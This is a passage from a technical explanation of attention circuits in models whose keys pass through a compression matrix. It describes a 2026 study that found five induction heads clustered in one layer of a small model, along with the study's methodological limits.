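$$x_i^T\,(W_{QR}^h)^T R_{j-i}\,W_{KR}^h\,x_j$$

This makes one part of the QK circuit easier to read than in a model with full rotary encoding. The term that goes through $c_j$ has the same table at every distance, and only the second term changes with distance.

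*Through the Bottleneck* (S, Sojitra and Chauhan, 2026) studies a 114-million-parameter model of this kind. It has 24 layers of 8 heads, and $W_D$ compresses 512 dimensions to 128. The researchers trained it on web text, code and mathematics, then fine-tuned it on simple children's stories. They found five induction heads among the 192, all five in layer 12, and strong previous-token heads in several earlier layers.

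They suggest that the shared compression makes induction heads more likely to form in the same layer. The equations make this plausible, because once $W_D$ in one layer keeps the record of the previous token, every head in that layer can use it, while a head in another layer depends on a different $W_D$. But the equations don't require it, and induction heads can also share a layer in ordinary attention. In the small attention-only models of 2022, they all formed in the last layer.

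This result comes from a single training run of one small model, with no ordinary-attention model trained on the same data for comparison. S and colleagues acknowledge both limits. Their test for induction heads was also weaker than the one in the 2022 paper, because they measured attention on 50 story passages instead of repeated random tokens and did not check whether the heads copy. The five heads scored only 0.19 to 0.25, so most of their attention went elsewhere. Training matched pairs of models from several random seeds would show whether the clustering is related to compression.
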